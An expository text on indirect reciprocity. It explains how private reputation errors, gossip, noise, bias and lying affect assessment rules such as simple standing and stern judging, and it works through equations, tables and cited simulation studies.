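Simple standing and stern judging are stable because everyone shares the same labels. If people keep their own labels, one observer can be wrong about a player while everyone else is right. Takahashi and Mashima stressed the importance of these subjective errors in a 2006 paper. Later work found that these errors damage some rules far more than others, and that stern judging, which did very well with public labels, is among the worst affected.

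### The image matrix

With public labels, a list with one entry per player describes everyone's reputation. Private labels require a table, which theorists call the *image matrix*, with a row for each observer and a column for each player. Each entry records whether that observer considers that player good or bad. The share good, g, is the fraction of entries that are "good".

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) gives an example of how one error can spread through the matrix. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla all think well of each other and all use simple standing or stern judging. Ben helps Anna, but Carla makes an assessment error and marks him bad. Ben then asks Carla for help, and she refuses, which she considers justified. Anna and Ben still think Ben is good, so they mark Carla bad. The matrix now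 has three bad entries: Carla's opinion of Ben, and Anna's and Ben's opinions of Carla.

| Observer | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | good | good | bad |
| Ben | good | good | bad |
| Carla | good | bad | good |

Carla was wrong about Ben, and she ends up with the worse reputation. If Anna now refuses to help Carla, Anna and Ben will approve but Carla will not, so the three will also disagree about Anna.

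### Which disagreements spread

Whether a disagreement spreads depends on the rule. Suppose again that Carla thinks Ben is good and Dan thinks he is bad. Both watch Anna, who either helps Ben or refuses, and neither makes an error. The table shows what they then think of Anna.

| Assessment rule | Anna helps Ben | Anna refuses Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | both: good | both: bad |
| Simple standing | both: good | Carla: bad, Dan: good |
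| Stern judging | Carla: good, Dan: bad | Carla: bad, Dan: good |
| Shunning | Carla: good, Dan: bad | both: bad |

Under stern judging, Carla and Dan disagree about Anna whatever she does, then about the next person who deals with Anna, and so on. Two stern judges who agree about the recipient also agree about the donor, so without new errors the amount of disagreement stays the same on average. Uchida and Sasaki conclude that stern judging cannot repair a mismatch between two observers.

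Under simple standing, an act of help ends disagreement about the donor, because every observer labels the donor good. Most disagreements therefore end quickly as long as most people help. Under shunning, a refusal ends disagreement, but it does so by making everyone think badly of the donor. Under image scoring, disagreement about a recipient never spreads to the donor.

### The collapse of stern judging

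Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 stern judges who all started with good labels. Each act was observed by 99% of the population, and observers made an assessment error 1% of the time. After 50 updates, some players had bad labels because they had failed to help, but nearly everyone agreed on who these players were. After 5,000 updates, when each player had been the donor about 50 times, this agreement had broken down. In the long run, there were as many bad labels as good ones.

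A short calculation shows why. Let d be the probability that two random players disagree about a third, and suppose for simplicity that everyone sees every act. Two observers who disagree about the recipient also disagree about the donor, unless exactly one of them makes an assessment error, which happens with probability 2μ(1 − μ). Two who agree about the recipient come to disagree about the donor with that same probability. Disagreement therefore settles where

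d = d [1 − 2μ(1 − μ)] + (1 − d) × 2μ(1 − μ),

which gives d = 1/2 for any μ above zero. More accurate observers only delay this outcome. If everyone agrees at the start and each player is the donor once per round, then with μ = 0.02, d reaches about 0.28 after 10 rounds and 0.49 after 50.

The share good, g, follows from d, because a stern judge approves of a discriminator exactly when the two agree about the recipient. When they agree, the donor helps a recipient both consider good or refuses one both consider bad, and the observer approves either way. When they disagree, the donor does what the observer considers wrong. Once agreement is no more likely than disagreement, the observer approves half the time, so g = 1/2. Implementation and assessment errors don't change this, because they turn as many bad verdicts into good ones as good verdicts into bad ones.

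Uchida and Sasaki proved the result without assuming that everyone sees every act. They found that if observers make any assessment errors, or if any share of the population misses each act, the only possible long-run value of g is 1/2. If everyone sees every act and nobody makes an assessment error, g is instead 1/(1 + ε), or 0.98 with ε = 0.02.

Cooperation can't survive at g = 1/2. Whoever the recipient is, half of the observers would label the donor good for helping and the other half for refusing, so neither choice improves the donor's chance of a good label. In the running example, discriminators earn 1.96 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. Half the population also considers someone who always refuses to be good, so a refuser receives just as much help but never gives any, and earns 2.45. Refusers therefore take over, however large the benefit b is.

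A population can have g = 1/2 without its opinions being random. In the simulations in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017), stern judges split into two groups of about the same size, which thought well of their own members and badly of the other group. Le and colleagues also found such camps. Two neighbours in the same camp might see nothing wrong with their rule, because they agree about everyone. But refusers do just as well here, because when someone refuses to help a member of one camp, that camp disapproves and the other approves.

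### The other rules when opinions are independent

The effect of disagreement on the remaining rules depends on how closely people's opinions match. In the simplest case, only a few people see each act, so any two players base their opinions of a third on different acts, and their opinions are practically independent. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) gives the equations for this case.

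Take simple standing in the running example, where everyone is a discriminator and ε = μ = 0.02. There are three possibilities:

- With probability g², the donor and the observer both think the recipient is good. The donor tries to help and comes out good with probability 0.9608.
- With probability g(1 − g), the observer thinks the recipient is good but the donor does not. The donor refuses and comes out good only through an assessment error, with probability 0.02.
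- With probability 1 − g, the observer thinks the recipient is bad. The donor then comes out good with probability 0.98, whatever they do.

The share good therefore settles where

g = 0.9608 g² + 0.02 g(1 − g) + 0.98 (1 − g),

which gives g = 0.83, compared with 0.96 when labels are public. The second possibility causes the difference, because it can't arise when everyone shares the same labels.

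Reducing errors also helps less than it does when labels are public. Let x be the share of labels that are bad. When errors are rare, they directly contribute about μ + ε to this share, and refusals that the observer considers unjustified add x(1 − x). So x ≈ x(1 − x) + μ + ε, which makes x close to the square root of μ + ε. With both error rates at 0.001, about 4.3% of labels are bad, compared with 0.2% when labels are public.

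Shunning fares much worse. A donor needs both parties to think well of the recipient, since a donor who thinks the recipient is bad will refuse, and an observer who thinks so will disapprove in any case. The equation is

g = 0.9608 g² + 0.02 (1 − g²),

and g falls to about 0.02. Nearly all the remaining good labels are assessment errors. With public labels, g was 0.34 because the whole population shared such an error. Everyone then helped the lucky player, and most of those who helped became good themselves. With private labels, only one observer makes the error, and it usually leads nowhere.

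Image scoring stays at 0.34 because it ignores the recipient's label, so disagreement about that label has no effect. Staying (L7), under which a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps their old label, falls from 0.96 to the same 0.34. An observer updates the donor's label only when the observer thinks the recipient is good, but the donor acts on their own, unrelated opinion of the recipient, so the donor seems to the observer to help or refuse at random.

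The table compares the share of players seen as good under public labels and under independent private opinions. The last three columns cover the private case. They show what discriminators earn over one turn as donor and one as recipient, and what a lone newcomer would earn by always refusing or always helping.

| Assessment rule | g, public | g, private | Discriminators | Always refuse | Always help |
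|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 3.73 |
| Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.83 | 3.27 | 0.88 | 3.74 |
| Stern judging | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.45 | 1.47 |
| Shunning | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| Staying | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 3.73 |

These values of g don't depend on the labels people start with. Morsky and colleagues proved that, for all five rules, reputations converge to a single stable equilibrium, whether labels are public or private. Staying has a second equilibrium in which everyone is bad, but it is unstable, so a few good labels will move the population away from it. Most earlier models assumed that reputations settle before strategies change. The proof covers infinitely large populations with a fixed mix of strategies.

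### Why many good labels don't make a rule stable

Simple standing keeps most labels good even when observers form their opinions independently, but discriminators still earn less than unconditional helpers (3.27 against 3.74). The share of good labels shows how much discriminators help each other while they are common, but not whether they will remain common.

Glynatsi and colleagues showed that when labels are public, a donor gains by helping if this raises the donor's chance of a good label by more than c/b. Discriminators are stable only if helping does so with good recipients and not with bad ones. This can't happen when opinions are independent. A donor's opinion of a recipient then doesn't help predict the observer's opinion of that recipient, so trying to help raises the donor's chance of a good label by the same amount whether the donor thinks the recipient is good or bad.

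In the running example, the rise is 0.94 under image scoring and staying, 0.78 under simple standing, 0.02 under shunning and 0 under stern judging. Helping is the better choice only when the rise exceeds 0.2, so it is best to help everyone under the first three rules and refuse everyone under the last two. Discriminating is never the best choice. Leimar and Hammerstein raised this objection against image scoring, and it also applies to the other rules when opinions are independent.

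No value of b/c makes discriminators stable either. Under simple standing, refusers do better than discriminators when b/c is below about 1.28, and unconditional helpers do better than discriminators when it is above that. The two thresholds are equal because both depend on the same rise of 0.78. Discriminators can be stable only if observers' opinions are at least correlated with their own.

### When everyone sees the same acts

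Opinions are correlated when everybody sees every act and only the assessment errors are private. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) works out the structure of the image matrix in this case. It calculates each player's *goodness*, the share of the population that thinks the player is good.

Under stern judging, everyone's goodness is close to 1/2. Under simple standing, players fall into distinct groups, and the running example shows how:

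1. A donor helps someone who is widely respected. Everyone approves except the 2% who make an assessment error, so the donor's goodness is 0.98.
2. A donor wrongly thinks a respected person is bad, and refuses. Nearly everyone else thinks the recipient is good, so the donor's goodness falls to about 0.04.
3. Another donor refuses to help this outcast. Nearly everyone accepts the refusal, and the second donor's goodness is about 0.94.

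Most players are in the first group, and the average goodness is 0.94, close to the public value of 0.96. Players who always refuse have an average goodness of about 0.08. Observers using simple standing can therefore still tell helpers from refusers, but those using stern judging no longer can.

In the 2023 paper, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested all 16 second-order rules against each other, with players who help those they see as good. They left out implementation errors, which made no qualitative difference as far as they had checked. Only three rules can be evolutionarily stable:

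- **Simple standing** is stable if b/c lies between a lower and an upper bound, and this range widens as assessment errors become rarer. With μ = 0.1, it is stable at b/c = 3 but not at 1.1 or 20. Below the range, image scoring can invade. Above it, a rule that labels everyone good can. When errors are rare, donors help in a share of about 1 − 2μ of all interactions.
- **Shunning** is stable only in a narrow range of b/c, which is widest when μ is about 0.1. When errors are rare, donors help in a share of only about μ of all interactions, so stability here brings little cooperation.
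- **Labelling everyone bad** is always stable, and nobody means to help.

Stern judging is never stable, whatever the values of b/c and μ.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki predict that simple standing plays a key role in sustaining cooperation when opinions are private. But their model has no players who help everyone. Players whose rule is to label everyone good still make assessment errors, so with μ = 0.02 they label 2% of people bad and refuse to help them. Players who ignore labels and always help are harder to resist than these.

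Suppose there are no implementation errors and assessment errors are rare. A discriminator under simple standing then refuses to help with a probability of about 2μ. About half of these refusals result from the discriminator's own mistaken label, and nearly everyone condemns these refusals. The other half target people who have just been condemned for such a refusal, and nearly everyone accepts these. Someone who always helps gives up c on all of these occasions but avoids losing b on half of them, so always helping is better if b/c is above 2. But discriminators can resist the error-prone players who label everyone good until b/c is about 14 when μ = 0.02.

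In the running example, implementation errors add more justified refusals, which raises the threshold from 2 to about 2.9, still below the b/c of 5. Discriminators earn 3.69, slightly less than the 3.73 that unconditional helpers earn, whereas in the public case discriminators were ahead by 0.04. Simple standing therefore resists refusers well, but unconditional helpers gradually replace discriminators, and refusers can exploit the helpers once enough of them have accumulated.

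### How the leading eight fared

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all the leading eight with private labels. The donor and recipient always knew what the donor had done, and every other player saw it with a probability of 0.9. Everyone who learned of an act had a 0.05 probability, independent of the others, of mistaking help for a refusal or a refusal for help. Since most of the eight are third-order rules, earlier disagreements about the recipient or the donor's old label could lead observers to disagree about the donor's new label.

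Hilbe and colleagues first kept everyone's strategy fixed in a population of 90. A third of the players followed one of the eight norms, a third always helped and labelled everyone good, and a third always refused and labelled everyone bad. Followers of four of the norms often mislabelled the refusers as good, 31% of the time under simple standing (L3) and L4, 42% under L5 and 50% under stern judging (L6). Under all four norms, refusers can earn a good label by refusing to help each other, and this becomes easier the more of them there are.

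Judging (L8) does not let bad donors become good in this way, but its followers ended up labelling everybody bad. Only standing (L1), consistent standing (L2) and staying (L7) avoided both failures.

The simulations also showed how one wrong opinion can turn a whole group against the person who holds it. A follower of a norm misperceives an act, thinks an unconditional helper is bad and refuses to help. The other followers know that the helper deserved help, so they all mark the refuser bad, even though the refuser applied the rule as correctly as they did.

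Hilbe and colleagues studied the effects of a single disagreement in a population where everyone followed the same norm and all labels but one were good. With no further errors, some norms always restored full agreement, but under others the population could get stuck with players thinking badly of each other. Populations following stern judging or judging were the least likely to recover and took the longest. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues describe such failures as splitting the population into separate communities that consider each other bad even though they all follow the same norm. They also show that recovery is faster when people keep graded scores instead of two labels.

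Next, Hilbe and colleagues let strategies evolve. Each of the eight norms competed against two other strategies, always helping and always refusing, in a population of 50 with b = 5 and c = 1. Players tended to copy those who earned more and rarely switched to a strategy at random. The table shows how each norm did.

| Norm | Result |
|---|---|
| L1 (standing), L7 (staying) | Common less than a third of the time. Unconditional helpers replace the norm, refusers replace the helpers, and the norm then returns. |
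| L2 (consistent standing) | The population mostly settles on it. |
| L3 (simple standing), L4, L5, L6 (stern judging) | Present less than 1% of the time. Nearly everyone refuses. |
| L8 (judging) | Common, but its followers never help. |

Even consistent standing did not produce full cooperation. When Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of acts that people saw, donors rarely helped in more than 65% of interactions. A population that follows this norm always recovers from a single disagreement, but recovery can take so long that new errors occur in the meantime. With perception errors above 5%, donors helped less than 70% of the time even when everyone followed the norm and saw every act. Further simulations suggested that norms differing from it in one instruction might be able to replace it.

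The three norms that produced any cooperation did best at intermediate benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c). Refusers took over when the ratio was too low, and unconditional helpers took over when it was too high. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found similar bounds for simple standing.

*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* offers a simple explanation of which norms suffer most from private labels. If a norm condemns good donors for helping bad recipients, helpful people lose their reputations whenever an observer disagrees with them about a recipient. Under four of the leading eight norms (standing, simple standing, L4 and staying), the donor stays good. With public labels, by contrast, Santos and colleagues had found that the norms that condemn such help did best.

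The condition explains why stern judging and judging fail, but it doesn't explain all of the results in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Consistent standing violates it and was the most successful of the eight norms, while simple standing and L4 meet it and almost disappeared. A norm also has to stop refusers from regaining a good reputation by refusing each other. Standing and staying meet both requirements, but Hilbe and colleagues found that they are vulnerable to unconditional helpers. Consistent standing holds those helpers back by counting help to bad recipients as bad, but its own followers disagree more as a result.

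### Why the studies disagree about simple standing

Simple standing can be stable according to Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, but it almost never occurred in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain that they examined whether a rare newcomer earns more than the residents in a very large population, whereas Hilbe and colleagues examined how often each strategy is common in a small population where chance also plays a part. A norm can resist most newcomers and still be rare if it seldom returns after it has been lost. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, once everyone refused to help, a single follower of simple standing had less than a 0.1% chance of taking over the population.

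The 2017 simulations by Sasaki and colleagues support this explanation. In them, 400 players were arranged on a ring, and each interacted with and copied only a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Everyone saw every act in the population. At the start, about a third of the players were discriminators using one of the four second-order rules, a third always helped and a third always refused. Implementation and assessment errors each had a probability of 0.01, and implementation errors could turn help into refusal or refusal into help. All labels went back to good at the start of every generation.

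With private errors, simple standing led to nearly full cooperation over a wide range of benefits and numbers of neighbours, even when all players were neighbours. Unconditional helpers sometimes replaced some of the discriminators, but refusers did not, as the payoffs in the running example would suggest. Conditions were much more favourable to the rule than in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, because it was common from the beginning, errors were rarer and no one began a generation with a bad reputation.

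The clean slate also affected the results for stern judging. When each generation lasted 50 rounds, stern judging could achieve almost full cooperation if the benefit was high and players had few neighbours. With 1,000 rounds, it reached at most an intermediate level, and only when players had two neighbours. This is consistent with disagreement building up over time. By the formula for d, with μ = 0.01, two stern judges disagree on average a little under 30% of the time over the first 50 rounds, but 49% over 1,000. Stern judging may therefore work in groups that don't last long, or that regularly forget old grievances.

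Image scoring gained the most from the network. It can't sustain cooperation in a population where everyone meets everyone, but on sparse networks it sometimes produced more help than any other rule. Players with the same strategy formed clusters, and these replaced each other in a repeating cycle. Unconditional helpers spread into areas held by discriminators, refusers spread among the helpers, and discriminators then replaced the refusers. With more neighbours, the clusters broke down and cooperation disappeared. Private errors made little difference, since under image scoring one disagreement doesn't lead to others.

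The cooperation rate under shunning was at most 0.6 with public errors and at most 0.2 with private ones. In the longer simulations with private errors, shunning produced no cooperation unless players had only two neighbours.

### When some observers are more careless than others

All of these studies give every observer the same error rate. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, instead gave each of 100 players their own rate of assessment errors, from 0 to 1/2. A player with a rate of 1/2 labels people good or bad at random. All players followed the same leading-eight rule and saw every act.

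Under L1 to L5, careless observers thought worse of other people than careful ones did. For simple standing, Le and Baek derive that an observer who never makes mistakes sees about 75% of others as good, while one who labels at random sees 50% as good. Under stern judging, every observer sees 50% of others as good, however careful they are.

Judging (L8) was the only one of the eight norms under which careless observers rated others more favorably than careful ones did. In Le and Baek's approximation, an observer who never makes mistakes sees practically nobody as good, while one with an error rate of 1/4 sees about 40% as good. Careless players therefore help more often than careful ones and earn less, which is why Le and Baek conclude that judging may be the best protected of the eight against assessment errors.

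This reverses the ranking only in a limited sense. Players who copy higher earners would become more careful under judging, but careful players are the ones who see nobody as good, so helping falls as the population becomes more accurate. The error rates are also very high, averaging 25%. At that level, even simple standing leaves almost two fifths of labels bad, so the results are weak evidence about populations in which most people judge fairly well.

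## Gossip as a remedy and as a source of error

People who judge each other privately can bring their opinions together by talking. Theorists have often justified assuming that reputations are public on the grounds that gossip quickly leads everyone to agree, but they rarely asked how much gossip that would take. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated the amount in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*.

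### How gossip reduces disagreement

In this model, everyone meets everyone else in each round, once as donor and once as recipient. Each observer then judges each donor by one of the donor's acts, picked at random. Two observers usually pick different acts, so their opinions are independent at first. A period of gossip follows before the next round. Each player always helps, always refuses or discriminates, and players copy higher earners slowly enough for reputations to settle between changes of strategy.

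Gossip can take two forms. In one, people copy their peers. Suppose a group of N people talk about Ben. In each round of gossip, everyone picks a random person and adopts that person's opinion of him. With probability 1/N, Carla and Dan pick the same person and end up agreeing. Otherwise they copy two different people, who disagree about Ben as often as any two people did before. A round of gossip therefore multiplies disagreement by 1 − 1/N, and T rounds multiply it by

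(1 − 1/N)^T ≈ e^(−T/N) = e^(−τ),

where τ = T/N is the scaled duration of gossip. Copying leaves the average opinion of Ben where it was, because good and bad opinions spread equally well.

In the other form, people consult a single source, a group member chosen at random. Each person asks the source about Ben with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own opinion. If Carla and Dan both ask, which has probability Q², they agree. If only one of them asks, or neither does, they hold the opinions of two different people and disagree as often as before. Disagreement shrinks by the factor 1 − Q², so the two forms are equivalent when

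τ = −ln(1 − Q²).

For example, consulting one source about 80% of the time has the same effect as peer gossip with τ = 1, which takes 100 rounds in a group of 100.

### How much gossip stern judging needs

Without gossip, stern judging leaves half of all labels bad, and refusers take over. Let x stand for b/c. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that a population of discriminators is stable under stern judging if two conditions hold. The benefit must exceed the threshold for public reputations,

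x > x* = 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)],

and gossip must last longer than

τ* = ln{[2 − x/(x − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] × x/(x − x*)}.

In the running example, x is 5 and x* is 1.06, so

τ* = ln(0.886 × 1.270) = ln 1.126, or about 0.12.

This corresponds to a Q of about 0.33. Refusers can no longer invade if everyone asks the same source about a third of the people they judge and relies on their own observations for the rest.

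Copying peers achieves the same result much more slowly. In a group of 100, a τ of 0.12 means about 12 rounds, so everyone has to copy 12 opinions of Ben, 12 of Anna and so on, then repeat the process after the next round of judging. That is almost 1,200 acts of gossip about Ben alone, whereas a single source would need to answer only about 33 questions. In a group of 1,000, it takes about 118,000 acts of gossip, against 334 questions. Most of the copying only passes existing disagreement from one pair of people to another. In an infinite population, two people would never pick the same peer, and no finite amount of gossip would reduce disagreement.

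The critical duration falls as helping becomes more worthwhile, from 0.34 when b/c is 2 to 0.06 when b/c is 10, but it never reaches zero. Errors raise it, to 0.19 when ε and μ are both 0.1 and b/c is 5.

Just above the critical duration, people still don't help each other much. The equations put the share of people with a good reputation at only 0.56 at that point and the average payoff at 2.18, compared with 3.77 when reputations are public. Gossip also doesn't start cooperation by itself. At τ = 0.4, a population of discriminators is stable, but so is one in which everyone refuses to help, and the outcome depends on how many discriminators the population starts with.

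### What gossip does for the other rules

The same equations give the share of people with a good reputation under simple standing and shunning. The table assumes that everyone discriminates and uses the error rates from the running example. It lists the number of gossip rounds for a group of 100.

| Duration τ | Rounds | Equivalent Q | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
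| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| endless | endless | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Stern judging gains the most from gossip, but simple standing still produces more help when people gossip a moderate amount. Stern judging catches up only when gossip goes on for a very long time.

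Simple standing also needs less gossip to keep refusers out. At b/c = 5 it needs none, and it needs some only when b/c is between 1.06 and about 1.28. Shunning needs the most, with a critical duration of 0.21. Discriminators under shunning then resist refusers, but fewer than 3% of labels are good, so this stability sustains little cooperation. Gossip doesn't change the share of good labels under image scoring, which ignores the recipient's label.

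### Why agreement matters

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe show that these results depend on how closely people's opinions match. Suppose Carla thinks well of Ben, and let *a* be the probability that Dan does too. Then *a* equals *g*, the share of people considered good, if their opinions are independent, and 1 if reputations are public.

Carla now has to decide whether to help Ben while Dan watches. If Dan thinks Ben is good, trying to help raises her chance of a good label from Dan by 0.94 in the running example. If he thinks Ben is bad, trying to help lowers that chance by 0.94 under stern judging, and makes no difference under simple standing or shunning. Since Carla doesn't know what Dan thinks, she can expect a rise of

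0.94a − 0.94(1 − a) = 0.94(2a − 1)

under stern judging, and of 0.94a under the other two rules. Helping is worth it only if this is more than c/b, which is 0.2. So a has to be above about 0.61 under stern judging, but only above about 0.21 under simple standing and shunning.

With peer gossip, 1 − a = (1 − g)e^(−τ). Under stern judging, g is 0.56 at the critical duration of τ = 0.12, so a is 0.61. At this duration, Carla is just confident enough that Dan shares her good opinion of Ben.

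For discriminators to be stable, Carla must also do better by refusing people she thinks are bad than by helping them, which is the harder condition for simple standing to meet. Dan will blame her if he thinks well of someone she refuses, so she should refuse only if the probability of that is below 0.21. With gossip, this probability is g × e^(−τ). It falls from 0.83 without gossip to 0.61 at τ = 0.4, and drops below 0.21 only when τ reaches about 1.5. At lower values of τ, unconditional helpers do better than discriminators under simple standing. Under stern judging, any amount of gossip that keeps out refusers also keeps out unconditional helpers.

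Simple standing can sustain cooperation with less gossip than this, because discriminators and unconditional helpers can settle into a stable mixture. Kawakatsu and colleagues therefore compare the rules only by how well they resist refusers.

Discriminators are never stable when opinions are completely independent, and Murase and Hilbe prove that the same is true of every cooperative second-order norm. In their argument, a newcomer ignores labels and helps at random, exactly as often as the residents help on average. The residents' help depends on their own opinions, so it also looks random to an observer whose opinions are unrelated to theirs. Observers therefore give the newcomer and the residents the same labels, both earn the same, and such newcomers can spread by chance. The argument also covers graded reputations and rules with longer memories, but not mixtures of several strategies.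 Nobody knows whether such mixtures could resist random helpers.

Kawakatsu and colleagues considered only newcomers who always help or always refuse. Murase and Hilbe obtained the same critical duration for newcomers with any action rule. They did not test newcomers who judge others differently, so a norm that passes their test could still lose to a group with its own assessment rule.

They also suggest that the need for agreement limits the size of groups that can rely on reputation, because opinions are harder to align in larger groups. The gossip model supports this for peer gossip, where the number of opinions each person has to copy about any one other person grows in proportion to group size. The support is much weaker for gossip from a shared source, where Q does not depend on group size.

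### Passing on acts or verdicts

Anna can gossip to Dan about Carla in two ways. She can report an act, "Carla refused to help Ben", and let Dan judge it, or she can pass on a verdict, "Carla is bad", which Dan adopts as his own. The model includes only the second kind of gossip.

Stern judging needs gossip about verdicts, not just about acts. Even if people heard about every act accurately, they would know only as much as if they had seen everything themselves, and stern judges who see every act still end up disagreeing half the time.

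Reports of acts work well under simple standing. Murase and Hilbe calculate that when everyone sees every act and 2% of assessments are wrong, a is about 0.98 under simple standing and 0.5 under stern judging. Verdicts also help, as the table shows, but simple standing depends on them less than stern judging does.

Image scoring requires information only about how people acted. Gossip can still be useful under this rule by telling donors about people they know nothing about, since donors must know more than a share c/b of labels to deter people from refusing to help. Kawakatsu and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit because everyone in it already has an opinion of everyone else.

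Gossip that passes on only a verdict can mislead when people use different rules. If Anna uses image scoring, she may call Carla bad only because Carla refused to help a cheat. Dan, a stern judge, would approve of that refusal, but he can't correct Anna's verdict if it is all he hears. If Anna instead tells him "Carla refused Ben, who cheats people", and he believes her about Ben, he can judge Carla by his own rule and Anna's opinion of Ben.

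### Mishearing and bias

So far, everyone has passed on opinions accurately. Kawakatsu and colleagues also model listeners who sometimes mistake a good opinion for a bad one, or the reverse, when they copy it. These mistakes add to assessment errors, and they accumulate because each opinion passes through many people.

Suppose a group of 100 gossips about Ben, who usually helps, and Eva, who usually refuses. At first 90% think well of Ben and 10% think well of Eva. Each time someone copies an opinion, there is a 1% chance that they mishear it, whether it is good or bad. By the model's formula, about 81% think well of Ben after 12 rounds and 19% think well of Eva. After 40 rounds the figures are 68% and 32%. If the gossip went on forever, both would tend towards 50% on average, and opinions would no longer reflect what people had seen Ben and Eva do.

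Endless gossip doesn't produce full agreement either. In each round, two people have a 1% chance of picking the same peer to listen to, which helps them agree, but each also has a 1% chance of mishearing. These effects balance when the two disagree about a third person 40% of the time. Even if the chance of mishearing is only 0.25%, they still disagree 25% of the time.

Noise therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain. Under stern judging, it raises the amount of gossip needed at any given b/c. It also raises the b/c below which even endless gossip is not enough, so noisy gossip never sustains cooperation as well as public reputations do.

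Errors in gossip may also be biased. Listeners may be quick to believe the worst, or forgiving people may report a bad person as good. Kawakatsu and colleagues kept the total amount of noise fixed and varied only its direction, with b/c at 5. When noise was low, the amount of gossip needed under stern judging fell steadily as the bias became more positive. When noise was higher, a slight negative bias increased the amount needed, but a strong one reduced it. With enough bias in either direction, the population needed less gossip than it would without noise.

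Stern judging is more stable when people agree about who is good and who is bad, even if they are wrong. Opinions diverge when mistakes go in both directions, but if nearly all mistakes make good people look bad, people come to agree that Ben is bad and approve of anyone who refuses to help him. The norm stays stable, but Ben is denied help even though he did nothing wrong.

Negative bias in gossip never helps under simple standing or shunning. Both rules distinguish helpers from refusers only when the recipient has a good reputation, and negative bias leaves fewer such recipients.

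### Lies and cross-checking

People sometimes mishear gossip, but they also lie about others for their own benefit. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, point out that such lies are more than another source of noise. Most models of reputation fix the error rate in advance, but lying can spread through the population if it benefits the liar and others copy it.

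The model has a gossiper, a listener and a target. The gossiper knows whether the target is cooperative. The listener believes the gossiper, and in the helping game helps the target only if told that the target is cooperative. The gossiper has a stake in both the listener and the target, meaning how much the gossiper shares in their gains and losses. This stake is high for a close ally, zero for a stranger and negative for a rival.

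If the listener helps, the target gains b and the listener loses c. The gossiper therefore wants the listener to help if

(stake in target) × b > (stake in listener) × c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, a gossiper who cares about the listener will want the listener to help the target whenever the gossiper's stake in the target is more than a fifth of their stake in the listener. This condition doesn't depend on what the target has done. Such a gossiper praises the target whether the target helped or cheated, and a gossiper with a smaller stake in the target criticizes the target in either case. The gossip is honest only when the truth happens to suit the gossiper, so the listener can learn about the gossiper's loyalties from it but nothing about the target.

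Honest gossip is more likely in games where the listener and the target both gain from working together. In these games, a gossiper will tell the truth about a cooperative target as long as the gossiper's combined stake in the listener and the target is positive.

The helping game in this model also leaves out the listener's own reputation. Suppose Anna's friend Carla can help Ben, who is a stranger to Anna. In a single game, Anna should call Ben a cheat, because Carla then avoids losing 1 unit of payoff by helping him. But in a population that uses simple standing or stern judging with public labels, Carla would lose her good label, worth about 4.7 to her, if she refused a good person. Telling the truth about Ben is then best for Carla. Reputation can therefore make gossip between friends more honest, but people still have a reason to lie for someone they care about more than the listener.

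False accusations can also appear to come true. Wu and colleagues describe two cooperative people who each hear that the other can't be trusted. Both refuse to cooperate, and each refusal seems to confirm what the other had heard.

A listener can guard against errors by asking more than one person. If each report is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three reports is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But gossip makes the errors less independent. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, the probability that two people's opinions of Ben go back to the same person is 1 − e^(−τ), which is 63% at τ = 1. By then, a listener who checks with several people will often hear one person's opinion repeated. Stern judging needs gossip to bring opinions into agreement, but agreement reached this way is weaker evidence that the opinions are correct.

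*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which cross-checking reduced false gossip about rivals only when competition for reputation was weak. Cross-checking did not sustain cooperation.

### False blame and false praise

In the donation game, donors can't choose their recipients, but in real life people often use gossip to decide whom to work with. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, simulated a population that used gossip this way. Its members belonged to several groups and played a public goods game, in which each member can pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared by all. Each group had some permanent members and chose the rest by reputation, which was based on experience and up to five phases of gossip.

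With only one phase of gossip, cooperation died out in groups of every size. Cooperators needed at least five phases to outcompete defectors in groups of 4, but only two in groups of 20. Cooperation was less robust when people could gossip only with those they thought well of, so even reports from defectors were useful.

Giardini and Vilone then made listeners mishear some reports. When listeners mistook good reports for bad ones, cooperation in groups of 4 survived until almost half of the good reports were misheard. Mistaking bad reports for good ones did much more harm, because it let defectors keep joining groups. Making both kinds of mistake was worst. Giardini and Vilone conclude that the principle of giving the accused the benefit of the doubt should be reversed when people choose partners.

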